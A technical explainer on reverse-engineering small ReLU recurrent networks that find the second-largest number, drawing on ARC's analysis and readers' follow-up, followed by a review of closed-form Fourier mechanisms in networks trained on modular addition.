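−h₇(t) = −R(t) + x(t−1)

Adding the three lines cancels R(t) and x(t−1), so only the leave-one-out maximum L(t, t−2) remains. Neuron 6 alone could not supply this maximum, because it holds the maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 1 adds that number back using neurons 2, 4 and 7, which together hold it, as shown above.

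What is left of the update is ReLU(L(t, t−2) − x(t)), and the identity turns this into max(L(t, t−2), x(t)) − x(t). The new number joins the maximum while the gap stays where it was. One step later that gap lies one place further back, so

h₁(t) = L(t, t−3) − x(t−1) = max(0, x(0), …, x(t−4), x(t−2), x(t−1)) − x(t−1).

The next table shows the outputs of all five neurons on the same sequence, extended by two numbers, 1.0 and 0.4. The last two columns show the combination h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ and x(t−2), the number that the combination should leave out.

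| t | Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 | h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ | Number left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | none yet |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
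| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At t = 4 the largest number so far is 1.2, at position 2. The combination leaves out that position, so it equals 0.8, the largest of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. At t = 5 it leaves out the 0.8, which does not change the maximum of 2.0.

Neurons 1 and 7 agree for the first six steps, and would always agree on a sequence where the number three places back never affected the maximum. In the last row that number is 2.0, and the two neurons differ. Neuron 7 equals 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6, the distance to the true maximum, whereas neuron 1 equals 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, the distance to the maximum without the 2.0. Neuron 1 receives this 1.2 from the combination column one step earlier, at t = 6.

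All five formulas for the activations, collected:

| Neuron | Activation after t steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | R(t−1) |
| 4 | R(t) − R(t−1) |
| 7 | R(t) − x(t−1) |
| 6 | L(t, t−2) − x(t−1) |
| 1 | L(t, t−3) − x(t−1) |

### What a leave-one-out maximum reveals

Ignoring a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the original five numbers, ignoring position 0, 1, 2 or 3 leaves a maximum of 2.0, while ignoring position 4, which holds the 2.0, leaves 1.2, the second-largest. A leave-one-out maximum below the full maximum therefore gives both the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, unless the second-largest is negative, in which case the zero floor replaces it with 0. At t = 2 in the table above, the combination leaves out the 0.5 and comes to 0, although the second-largest number is −0.3.

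The difference between the full maximum and a leave-one-out maximum is simple to obtain from the five activations, because the newest number drops out when one subtracts. After all ten numbers,

R(10) − L(10, 9) = h₄(10)

R(10) − L(10, 8) = h₇(10) − h₆(10)

R(10) − L(10, 7) = h₇(10) − h₁(10).

Each of these is zero unless the largest number is at position 9, 8 or 7, respectively. In that case it equals the largest number minus the second-largest, with the second-largest counted as zero if it is negative. The logits are weighted sums of the activations, so the output layer could use these differences directly. ARC does not give the output weights of M(16,10), so it is unclear whether the trained network does this.

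This also partly explains how the network can tell positions apart without a clock. The neurons ignore positions one, two or three places before the current one. Because the network always stops after ten numbers, "two places ago" means position 8 at the end.

However, the three leave-one-out maxima cover only the last three of the ten positions. The largest of ten Gaussian numbers is equally likely to be at any position, so in about seven sequences out of ten it is among the first seven numbers, and all three leave-one-out maxima equal the full maximum. On those sequences, the five neurons give the value of the largest number but not its position or that of the second-largest.

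### A network set by hand, with all ten maxima

Neuron 1's formula follows from neuron 6's by a repeatable step. The step takes a neuron that holds L(t, t−j) − x(t−1), adds neurons 2 and 4, and subtracts neuron 7 and the new input. The ReLU of the result holds the leave-one-out maximum with the omitted position one place further back. ARC generalised this idea and hand-built a model that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. The model has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network.

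The comparison somewhat favors the handcrafted model, since M(16,10) has sixteen neurons. By the general formula for the parameter count, a model with 22 neurons and ten inputs has 22 × 33 = 726 parameters, compared with 432 for M(16,10). ARC's result shows that leave-one-out maxima are a good basis for solving the task, but not that M(16,10) solves it that way.

ARC writes only that the model "leverages" the ten maxima, without explaining how the output layer turns them into an answer. This omission matters because the ten maxima at the end of a sequence don't contain the answer. If we swap the 1.2 and the 0.8 in the earlier example, the sequence becomes 0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 2.0. The second-largest number moves from position 2 to position 3, but the five leave-one-out maxima are still 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.2. The maxima give the position of the largest number and the size of the second-largest,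 but not the second-largest's position, so the handcrafted model must also keep other information.

One design that would work stores the inputs themselves. Starting from the trained network's five neurons, seven more links in the chain complete the ten maxima, for a total of twelve neurons. Ten further neurons can hold the past inputs, each passing its value to the next at every step. Because activations can't be negative, they hold ReLU(x(k)) instead of x(k). That makes 22. The score for position k could then be

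ReLU(x(k)) + 2 L(10, k).

Suppose the largest number is A and the second-largest is B, both positive. The position of the largest scores A + 2B, since ignoring it leaves B as the largest. The position of the second-largest scores B + 2A, which is higher by A − B. Any other position also gets 2A but adds a number smaller than B, so the position of the second-largest always scores highest. Any factor above 1 in place of 2 gives the same result. In the five-number example, the scores are 4.5, 4.0, 5.2, 4.8 and 4.4, and position 2, which holds the 1.2, scores highest.

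This design can fail only when fewer than two of the numbers are positive. If exactly one is positive, the other nine positions tie, and a guess among them is right one time in nine. If none is positive, all ten tie at zero. At most one of ten Gaussian numbers is positive in 11 out of 1,024 sequences, so the accuracy, including lucky guesses, is 99.0%.

The 22 neurons and the 99% both match what ARC reports, so a design like this is plausible, but other designs could produce the same figures. One reason for doubt is that ARC's hand-built model for sequences of three numbers is right 99.99% of the time. A three-number version of the design above would be right only about 73% of the time, because it would have to guess whenever a sequence has at most one positive number, which is true of half of all sequences. ARC's three-number model must therefore rank negative numbers too, and its ten-number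 model may use some of the same method.

### What ARC could not explain

The five formulas describe the 5 input weights and 80 recurrent weights into five neurons, which make up 85 of the network's 432 parameters. Rounding sets 70 of the 85 to zero and the other 15 to +1 or −1, which is why such short formulas were possible. The remaining 347 parameters include every weight from the five neurons to the rest of the network, and the entire output layer.

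ARC has no formulas for the other eleven hidden neurons. Most of them are densely connected, so the approach that worked for the first five is much harder to apply to them. ARC refers to Zihao Chen's notes, *RNNs for the 2nd argmax*, for further discussion of the model, and readers have since studied several of the remaining neurons.

The handcrafted model does not fill this gap, because ARC has not found counterparts in it for most of the trained network's neurons. The two networks differ in size, so they cannot match completely. But M(16,10) has sixteen neurons, and the chain needs only twelve to form all ten maxima. If training had continued the chain the way neuron 1 continues neuron 6, seven more rows of the weight matrix would each have just four large recurrent weights, from neurons 2, 4 and 7 and from the previous neuron in the chain. Most of the eleven remaining rows are dense, which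 suggests that the network handles the earlier positions by some other method, perhaps one that shares neurons between positions.

ARC says the approximation error also becomes more significant for more complex neurons. Neuron 1 depends on four neurons whose formulas are approximate, and the formula for each later neuron in a chain would include the errors from earlier ones. Most important by ARC's standard, the formulas have not yet led to an adequate estimate of how often the network is right.

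## Neurons whose formula changes with the input

ARC has no formulas for eleven of the sixteen neurons in M(16,10). A neuron without one short formula may still have several, each correct for some of the inputs. A ReLU neuron outputs its sum unchanged when it is on and zero when it is off. Once we know which neurons are on at every step, only multiplication by weights and addition remain, so every activation is a weighted sum of the input numbers.

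This record of on and off neurons is the activation pattern. To write it into the update rule, let P(t) be a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on after t steps and zeros everywhere else. Then

h(t+1) = P(t+1) (W_hh h(t) + W_hi x(t))

and two steps unrolled give

h(2) = P(2) W_hh P(1) W_hi x(0) + P(2) W_hi x(1).

As long as the pattern stays the same, the coefficients of x(0) and x(1) are constant. In the hand-built two-neuron network, the input 3, 1 switches on neuron a at the first step and neuron b at the second, and b ends at x(0) − x(1) = 2. The input 7, −2 produces the same pattern, so the same formula applies and b ends at 9. All inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Because these networks have no biases, doubling an input never moves it to another region.

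### The six regions of M(2,2)

ARC used these regions to analyse M(2,2), its trained network with two neurons and ten parameters. After standardisation, the input weights are +1 for neuron a and −1 for neuron b. The recurrent weights are −p from a to a, q from b to a, r from a to b, and −s from b to b. Here p and s are positive and at most 1, and q and r are at least 1.

The output weights also have a simple sign pattern. Neuron a raises the logit for position 0 and lowers the one for position 1, and neuron b does the opposite. The network's answer depends only on the difference Δ, the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0, which is

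Δ = v b − u a

with u and v both positive. The network should pick the smaller number, so Δ should be positive when x(0) > x(1) and negative when x(1) > x(0).

At the first step, a positive x(0) switches on neuron a, and a negative one switches on neuron b. Working through the second step for each sign gives six regions.

| Input | On after two steps | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| x(0) > 0, x(1) below p x(0) | b | vr x(0) − v x(1) |
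| x(0) > 0, x(1) between p x(0) and r x(0) | a and b | (up + vr) x(0) − (u + v) x(1) |
| x(0) > 0, x(1) above r x(0) | a | up x(0) − u x(1) |
| x(0) < 0, x(1) above s x(0) | a | uq x(0) − u x(1) |
| x(0) < 0, x(1) between q x(0) and s x(0) | a and b | (uq + vs) x(0) − (u + v) x(1) |
| x(0) < 0, x(1) below q x(0) | b | vs x(0) − v x(1) |

In every row, Δ has the form c₀ x(0) − c₁ x(1) with both coefficients positive. In the four regions where only one neuron is on, the sizes of the weights guarantee a correct answer. In the top row, for example, x(1) is less than x(0), and r is at least 1, so r x(0) − x(1) is positive. The same reasoning applies to the other three rows.

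Errors can only occur in the two regions where both neurons are on, because these contain the line x(0) = x(1) where the right answer changes. The network's own answer changes where c₀ x(0) = c₁ x(1), and this is the same line only if c₀ = c₁. That requires

v(r − 1) = u(1 − p) when x(0) is positive, and

u(q − 1) = v(1 − s) when x(0) is negative.

Suppose the weights have the invented values u = v = 1, p = 0.5 and r = 1.5. Both sides of the first equation are then 0.5, and the network makes no errors for positive x(0). If r is 1.6 instead, Δ becomes 2.1 x(0) − 2 x(1). For the input (3, 3.1), Δ is 6.3 − 6.2 = 0.1, so the network picks position 1 even though the smaller number is at position 0. It makes this mistake whenever x(1) is between x(0) and 1.05 x(0).

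In M(2,2), ARC found that c₀ and c₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) in both regions. We can calculate the error rate from this difference. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 + ε, for small ε, makes an angle of about ε/2 with the diagonal. This leaves a thin wedge of wrong answers in each of the two regions, with a combined angle of ε. A pair of independent standard Gaussian numbers is equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is ε/(2π). With ε = 1/2,048, this is 1 in 12,868, close to the measured rate of about 1 in 13,000.

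ARC's hand-built two-neuron network has all four recurrent weights at +1 or −1. With p = r = 1, the region between p x(0) and r x(0) has no width, and the same is true on the negative side, so the wedges and their errors disappear. But the two equations also have many solutions with weights other than ±1, including the invented one above. Training only had to come close to one of these solutions, so the trained weights didn't need to approach ±1.

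### M(4,3) and its approximate symmetries

M(4,3), which has four neurons and three inputs, has at most 2 × 5 × 11 = 110 regions, compared with 2 × 3 = 6 for M(2,2). At the first step, the sign of x(0) gives two cases. At the second step, the four neurons can switch at four different values of x(1), which splits each case into at most five. At the third step, the four boundaries can cross one another, and four lines divide a plane into at most eleven pieces.

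ARC considers M(4,3) already too deep to explain adequately region by region alone. ARC reduces the work by using "various approximate symmetries" in the network, which let one calculation cover several regions that are nearly copies of each other.

The second-largest of three numbers is also the second-smallest, so changing all the signs leaves its position unchanged. The answer is position 2, counting from 0, for both 4, 9, 7 and −4, −9, −7. A network with this symmetry could have its neurons in pairs, with each neuron responding to an input as its partner responds to the negated input. The analysis for positive x(0) would then also apply to negative x(0), so 55 cases would cover all 110. In a trained network, such a symmetry holds only roughly, so each use of it saves work but adds some error.

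The full analysis is in notes by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton. Hilton's notes estimate the network's accuracy in two ways, which take different amounts of computation because they use different symmetries. ARC says it can roughly match the efficiency of random sampling for this network, though it is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is for M(2,2). The analysis also led ARC to handcraft a three-number model that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained network, so the difficulty of the task does not explain most of the trained network's errors.

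### Why the cases get out of hand in M(16,10)

ARC says it stopped here because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and M(16,10) is ten layers deep when unrolled. The same upper-bound calculation for sixteen neurons and ten steps gives about 4 × 10³¹ regions. The trained network may have far fewer, since the upper bound assumes that the boundaries cross as often as possible.

The formulas for the five neurons give a minimum for the number of possible on/off patterns. Neuron 4 is on exactly when the newest number is a positive record. Each new number can be a record or not, whatever came before it, so the number of possible patterns for this neuron doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 after ten. Neuron 6 adds more patterns because its state can vary when a number falls short of the running maximum. It is usually on, but it is off if the maximum arrived one step earlier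 and the new number is larger than everything before that maximum. Together, the two neurons have 5,741 possible patterns after ten steps, and the other fourteen neurons can only add to this.

ARC's formulas are useful because they merge many cases into one expression. Neuron 4 goes through 1,024 patterns, but the running maximum R(10) has only eleven possible formulas, zero and each of the ten inputs, and max(0, x(0), …, x(9)) covers them all. The dense neurons may have no expression that merges their cases so well, and anyone studying them has to choose which patterns to look at.

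### Choosing cases by fixed points

Researchers had a standard way to make this choice long before ARC's post. Sussillo and Barak proposed in 2013 to study a trained recurrent network near its fixed points, the hidden states that do not change when the network applies its update to a constant input. They also included slow points, which barely change. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), describe the procedure. A numerical search starts from hidden states that the network reaches on real inputs and adjusts them to minimise the squared distance between a state and its update. Near each point h* that the search finds, a linear approximation replaces the network:

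h(t+1) − h* ≈ J (h(t) − h*) + K (x(t) − x*)

Here x* is the constant input. J is the matrix of rates at which each neuron's next activation changes with each current activation, and K holds the corresponding rates for the input. A small disturbance fades along eigenvectors of J with eigenvalues smaller than 1 in magnitude, persists along those with an eigenvalue of 1, and grows along those with eigenvalues larger than 1 in magnitude.

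Smith and colleagues note that the search produces a collection of fixed points but no rule for which one to use at a given state. Errors also build up when the linear approximation runs forward over many steps, so for their comparison they had to restart it from the true state at every step. To avoid these problems, they trained a network together with a linear approximation that switches between points and another network that picks the point. On a task of remembering three binary signals, the trained system settled on eight fixed points, matching the eight possible memories. But when they started with an already trained network, the extra training changed its fixed points. Their method therefore suits cases where the network can be retrained, while the question about M(16,10) concerns one given set of weights.

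ARC's formulas let us check how well the original method would work on the five-neuron group. Suppose the maximum so far is R and the network then receives only zeros. With ARC's rounded weights, the group settles with neurons 2, 6, 7 and 1 at R and neuron 4 at zero. Every positive R gives such a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line, and the group's position on that line stores the maximum. Using the original method, we would find this memory and correctly conclude that it neither fades nor grows.

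But the linear approximation would miss how the memory changes. Neuron 4 is off at each of these points, so in the approximation the input has no effect on neurons 2 and 4. If R is 2 and a 5 arrives, neuron 4 should rise to 3, but the approximation keeps it at 0, and the stored maximum never changes. In a ReLU network, the linear formula is exact until a neuron switches on or off, and much of this group's computation depends on that switching.

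### A fit that depends on when the maximum arrived

In early 2026, readers of ARC's post tried other ways of dividing up the inputs. They reported their findings in forum comments about work in progress, which have not been reviewed.

One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, using the recurrent input to each, which is the part of its sum that comes from the other neurons, before the new number enters. Let M be the largest number so far, S the second-largest, and d the number of steps since M arrived, with d = 0 if M is the newest number. The reader approximated the recurrent input as

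a(d) M + b(d) max(S, 0)

with separate coefficients a(d) and b(d) for each neuron. (These are unrelated to neurons a and b of M(2,2).) For a given d this is a formula with only two terms, so the reader sorts inputs by the age of the maximum instead of by the full activation pattern.

We can derive what the coefficients should be for three of the four neurons. By ARC's formulas, neuron 7 receives the running maximum, neuron 6 the maximum without the newest number, and neuron 1 the maximum without the number before that. If the omitted number was the largest, max(S, 0) takes its place. So, whenever M is positive:

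| Neuron | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | M | M | M |
| 6 | max(S, 0) | M | M |
| 1 | M | max(S, 0) | M |

The entry M means a = 1 and b = 0, while max(S, 0) means a = 0 and b = 1. In the earlier sequence 0.5, −0.3, 1.2, 0.8, 2.0, 1.0, 0.4, the maximum 2.0 arrives at t = 5, when neuron 6 receives 1.2. At t = 6, neuron 6 receives 2.0 and neuron 1 receives 1.2. At t = 7, both receive 2.0.

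ARC has no formula for neuron 8. If neuron 8 continued the chain that leads from neuron 6 to neuron 1, its coefficients would switch at d = 2. The reader reports that the fitted coefficients change with d "in pleasing patterns". That could describe sharp switches like this one or a gradual rise and fall. The individual coefficients would show which it is, and how far the trained neurons depart from ARC's rounded weights.

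The fit has an R² of 0.992, so it accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the recurrent inputs, though R² is nearer 0.95 on some subsets. Taking square roots of the unexplained shares gives typical errors of about 9% and 22% of the inputs' standard deviation. The 0.992 is also weaker evidence than it looks. By ARC's formulas, after ten numbers the inputs to neurons 6 and 1 each differ from neuron 7's in only about one sequence in ten, so a model that ignored d and always predicted M might already score quite well. Yet the rare cases where the coefficients switch are the ones that matter for telling positions apart.

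The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this behaviour and had not looked at the other ten neurons. The reader also did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

### Keane's linear maps

To study that question, Keane simplified the inputs by setting every number except the largest two to zero. The network's accuracy rose to 100%. The two remaining numbers can be arranged in 90 ways, since the largest can be at any of ten positions and the second-largest at any of the other nine. Keane called sequences in which the largest comes first "forward" and the others "reverse".

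His comments also describe which of his "comparator" neurons ReLU holds at zero. If the largest number comes before the second-largest, each gap between them produces its own pattern. If the second-largest comes first, all the comparators switch off when the largest arrives. ARC's formulas predict part of this. The table gives the state of three neurons right after the later of the two numbers arrives, assuming both are positive.

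| Order of arrival | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest, then second-largest 1 step later | on | off | on |
| largest, then second-largest 2 steps later | on | on | off |
| largest, then second-largest 3 or more steps later | on | on | on |
| second-largest, then largest | off | off | off |

If these neurons are among Keane's comparators, his observation agrees with the formulas for gaps of one and two steps. For longer gaps, other neurons would have to supply the distinct patterns.

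To explain how the network reports a position, Keane describes the hidden state as following a spiral. When a number arrives, it starts a signal whose phase (its angle in a plane) advances at each step. The final angle therefore indicates how long ago the number arrived, and the output weights convert it into a position. This would give the network a way to track time, which it otherwise lacks. It would also explain how two dimensions can serve ten positions, because the output weights for each position can point in a different direction around a circle.

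The spiral has much the same shape in forward and reverse sequences, so its shape alone is not enough to distinguish the largest number from the second-largest. Keane found an offset between the two kinds of sequence, about a quarter the size of the main signal. The offset is a term evaluated at the largest number's position minus the same term evaluated at the second-largest's, so swapping the two numbers reverses its sign. In a forward sequence, it lowers the score of the earlier position and raises the score of the later one, which is the correct answer.

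Jacob Hilton of ARC asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy. Hilton wrote that Keane would need to deduce correlations from the weights "rather than just observe them empirically", but thought Keane was getting close.

Keane's reply used activation patterns directly. He had found that the pattern is quite stable after a large number arrives, so he could treat it as known and multiply the later steps together. In the notation used above, if the second of the two nonzero numbers arrives at step k, the final hidden state is

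h(10) = P(10) W_hh P(9) W_hh … P(k+1) W_hh h(k).

The whole product in front of h(k) is a single matrix, which Keane calls Phi_post, with a different version for every arrangement of the two numbers. His figures for the two directions are quite different:

| | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of Phi_post, in size | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Gap to the next eigenvalue | small | larger |
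| Share of logit variance | 94–98% from the top three singular values | 87–93% from the top one |

The last row refers to the output weights multiplied by Phi_post. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. When only a few are large, only a few combinations of the sixteen activations noticeably affect the logits. Keane concludes that this readout is effectively two- to three-dimensional.

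Rescaling the neurons does not change the eigenvalues of Phi_post, but it changes the singular values of its product with the output weights. If Keane took the variance shares straight from those singular values, the shares would be different for another equally valid set of weights. The eigenvalues describe the effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly, but the network applies each Phi_post only once, so they are weaker evidence about how much a given sequence's signal grows.

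A bigger difference is that ARC measures accuracy on Gaussian sequences, where all ten numbers are nonzero. M(16,10) is wrong on 4.7% of those sequences but makes no errors when eight of the numbers are set to zero, so an explanation of the cases with zeros cannot account for the mistakes. The eight smaller numbers must cause them, by changing the activation pattern or by adding their own traces to the signal, and an estimate of the accuracy would have to include both effects.

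Keane was unsure whether his reply had "exactly followed the brief". About six months later, in a comment that appears to refer to these networks, Hilton called the progress in the comments "fairly marginal" and did not think it had brought ARC's challenge much closer to a solution.

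## Closed forms in networks that do arithmetic

The formulas in M(16,10) contain maxima because its task is to compare numbers. Networks trained on other tasks have different kinds of closed forms. Researchers have studied one of these tasks, modular addition, especially closely. Adding two whole numbers modulo p means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by p. For example, 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12, as on a clock.

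These networks have a separate input for each number from 0 to p − 1, which is 1 if that number is present and 0 otherwise. A neuron's weights from the first operand therefore work like a lookup table with p entries, and the input contains no information about the order of the numbers, such as that 3 comes after 2. Even so, the entries in these tables follow smooth waves after training.

### Why cosines fit

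Any table with p entries is a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. A wave's frequency f is the number of complete cycles it makes as the input goes from 0 to p. A random table needs all the frequencies, about p/2 of them. A neuron has a short formula if a single frequency accounts for nearly all of its table.

Cosines suit the task because a wave with a whole number of cycles wraps around just as modular addition does. Also, adding a fixed amount to the input turns a cosine into a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of the same frequency, so a network needs only two numbers per frequency to represent an input and every shifted version of it.

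Let a and b be the two inputs and c a possible answer. For a given frequency, write A, B and C for the angles 2πfa/p, 2πfb/p and 2πfc/p. Up to a constant factor, the general form of a neuron's activation is

ReLU(cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ))

and the neuron's weight to the logit for c is proportional to cos(C + φ + ψ). The constants φ and ψ are phases, which set where each wave has its peak.

A small case with p = 5 and f = 1 shows how such neurons add. It needs three neurons, with φ and ψ both at 0°, 120° or 240°. We replace ReLU with squaring to make the result exact. To add 3 and 4, we use the angles A = 216° and B = 288°.

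| Phase | cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.809 + 0.309 = −0.500 | 0.250 |
| 120° | 0.914 + 0.669 = 1.583 | 2.505 |
| 240° | −0.105 − 0.978 = −1.083 | 1.172 |

Multiplying the squares by the output weights and adding them up gives logits of −1.59, 0.61, 1.96, 0.61 and −1.59 for the answers 0 to 4. The largest logit is for 2, which is correct because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

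For any inputs, the logit for c from these three neurons is

3 cos²((A − B)/2) cos(A + B − C).

The last factor is largest when c is the right answer. The factor in front is the same for every c, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it shrinks all the logits when a and b are far apart on the circle. The top logit is 3 when a = b and 0.29 when they are two places apart.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly when the modulus is larger. For p = 113, the best wrong answer scores only 0.15% less than the right one. Using several frequencies solves this, because a wrong answer that scores well on one frequency scores badly on others. With the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, equally weighted, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

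### Five frequencies in a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found those frequencies in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The network had 512 neurons and attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised these pairs, and its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. The study's main purpose was to explain this delayed jump, which researchers call grokking.

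The frequencies appeared when Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the network's embedding, the list of numbers with which it represents each input. Of 56 possible frequencies, six had a non-negligible size, and later parts of the network used five of them. According to the study, the attention and the neurons then multiply the waves together, using the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

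and its counterpart for the sine. The output weights combine the results into cos(A + B − C). A sum of such terms over the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits.

Formulas can also approximate individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of pairs of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the fit explained more than 85% of the variance. When they replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the fitted formulas, the loss (the measure of error used in training) rose by 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. The other 79 neurons kept their original activations, so the test doesn't show that the network could work with the formulas alone.

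A stricter version of the test kept only the parts of each formula that correspond to cos(A + B) and sin(A + B). The loss then fell by 77%, which suggests that much of what the fit left out, and some of what it included, made the network's predictions worse. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting all other frequencies lowered it by 70%.

### Weights for a whole network

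Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down formulas for every weight in a network. His network has a single hidden layer, no biases and no attention, and its neurons square their sums. Neuron k has frequency k and the weights

cos(2πka/p + φ₁) from the first number,

cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) from the second, and

cos(2πkc/p + φ₃) to the logit for c.

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random and different for every neuron, but φ₃ must equal φ₁ + φ₂.

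Multiplying out the square and the output weight gives nine waves per neuron. In one of these, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the phases cancel because of the condition on φ₃. When c is the right answer, this wave equals 1 in every neuron, so the contributions add up. The other eight keep random phases and mostly cancel across the network. For p = 97 and 485 neurons, the matching waves add up to about 242, while the random ones typically leave a remainder of about 22. With 97 neurons, the figures are 48 and 10. The matching total grows in proportion to the number of neurons and the remainder only with its square root, so a wide enough network makes no mistakes.

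Gromov reports that the formulas reach 100% accuracy when the network is wide enough, and that the same weights also work with ReLU in a still wider network. Trained networks came close to this solution. Their weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was strongly concentrated around 0, more so when they were trained with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. At a given width, they were also more accurate than the formulas, because trained phases can cancel better than random ones.

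The same construction covers other functions. Replacing a and b in the weights with their squares gives a formula for a² + b² modulo p. For (a + b)², the formula is only about 50% accurate, because the readout has to undo the squaring and a square generally has two roots. Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication, although trained networks could learn it. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies Fourier mechanisms for multiplication in small transformers.

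### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks' logits can fit the same formula even if the networks compute them by different steps. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A's attention was constant, so Model A added the two embeddings. Both models placed the numbers on circles, one per frequency, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the models added the numbers differently.

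They gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. It multiplies coordinates to get a point at the angle A + B, as if turning the hour hand by the second number. Its logit for c is

cos(A + B − C).

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12 and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The network then has to treat the two ends of the line alike, which requires only absolute values, and ReLU supplies those easily. The resulting logit is

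|cos((A − B)/2)| cos(A + B − C).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It resembles the squared cosine in the example modulo 5, and it causes the method's main weakness. Although the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, their midpoints are all at the centre. With an odd modulus, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to classify.

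When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's embedding to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. They also compared both models using three other measurements.

| | Model A, constant attention | Model B, ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

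Gradient symmetry is high if small changes to the two embeddings affect the logits in the same way, as the Pizza predicts but the Clock does not. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct logit depends mainly on how far apart a and b are. Model A's accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle and much higher with three. The circles compensate for each other because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not opposite on another.

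Zhong and colleagues moved networks between the two types by adjusting the strength of the attention, and found abrupt changes along the way. Some networks appeared to contain several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Two networks with the same behaviour therefore seemed to need different formulas, and this possibility also makes tests of an isolated group of neurons harder to interpret.

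### Neurons as terms of an integral

Zhong and colleagues determined what the ReLU layer did in Model A by running every input through it, but this did not explain how ReLU neurons produce a smooth cosine. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this for transformers with constant attention in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their main network has 512 neurons, adds modulo 59 and uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

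In this network, each neuron uses nearly the same phase φ for both inputs, so its sum factors as

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) = 2 cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2 + φ).

The factor 2 cos((A − B)/2) is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so we can set it aside. (If it is negative, it reverses the sign inside the ReLU, but the result below is the same.) Yip and colleagues also found that the phase of a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice its input phase. What each neuron adds to the logit for c is therefore proportional to

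ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 + φ)) cos(C + 2φ).

This is one function evaluated at a different φ for each neuron. If we plot it against φ, each neuron's contribution is the area of a rectangle under the curve. The neuron's phase gives the rectangle's position and the size of its weights gives the width. Adding up the neurons approximates the area under the whole curve, and that area is exactly

(2/3) cos(A + B − C).

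The 2/3 comes from the shape of ReLU. As a sum of waves, ReLU(cos x) equals 1/π + (1/2) cos x + (2/(3π)) cos 2x, plus smaller terms of higher frequency. Like cos 2x, the output weight goes through two cycles as φ goes through one, so every other term cancels over a full cycle of φ. Here x = (A + B)/2 + φ, so 2x = A + B + 2φ, which contains the sum A + B.

The rectangles approximate the integral closely. Yip and colleagues found that, over all inputs, the difference was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Neighbouring phases at frequency 12 are 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. That many evenly spaced rectangles of equal width would give an error below 0.1%, so most of the actual error comes from the uneven spacing and widths that training produced.

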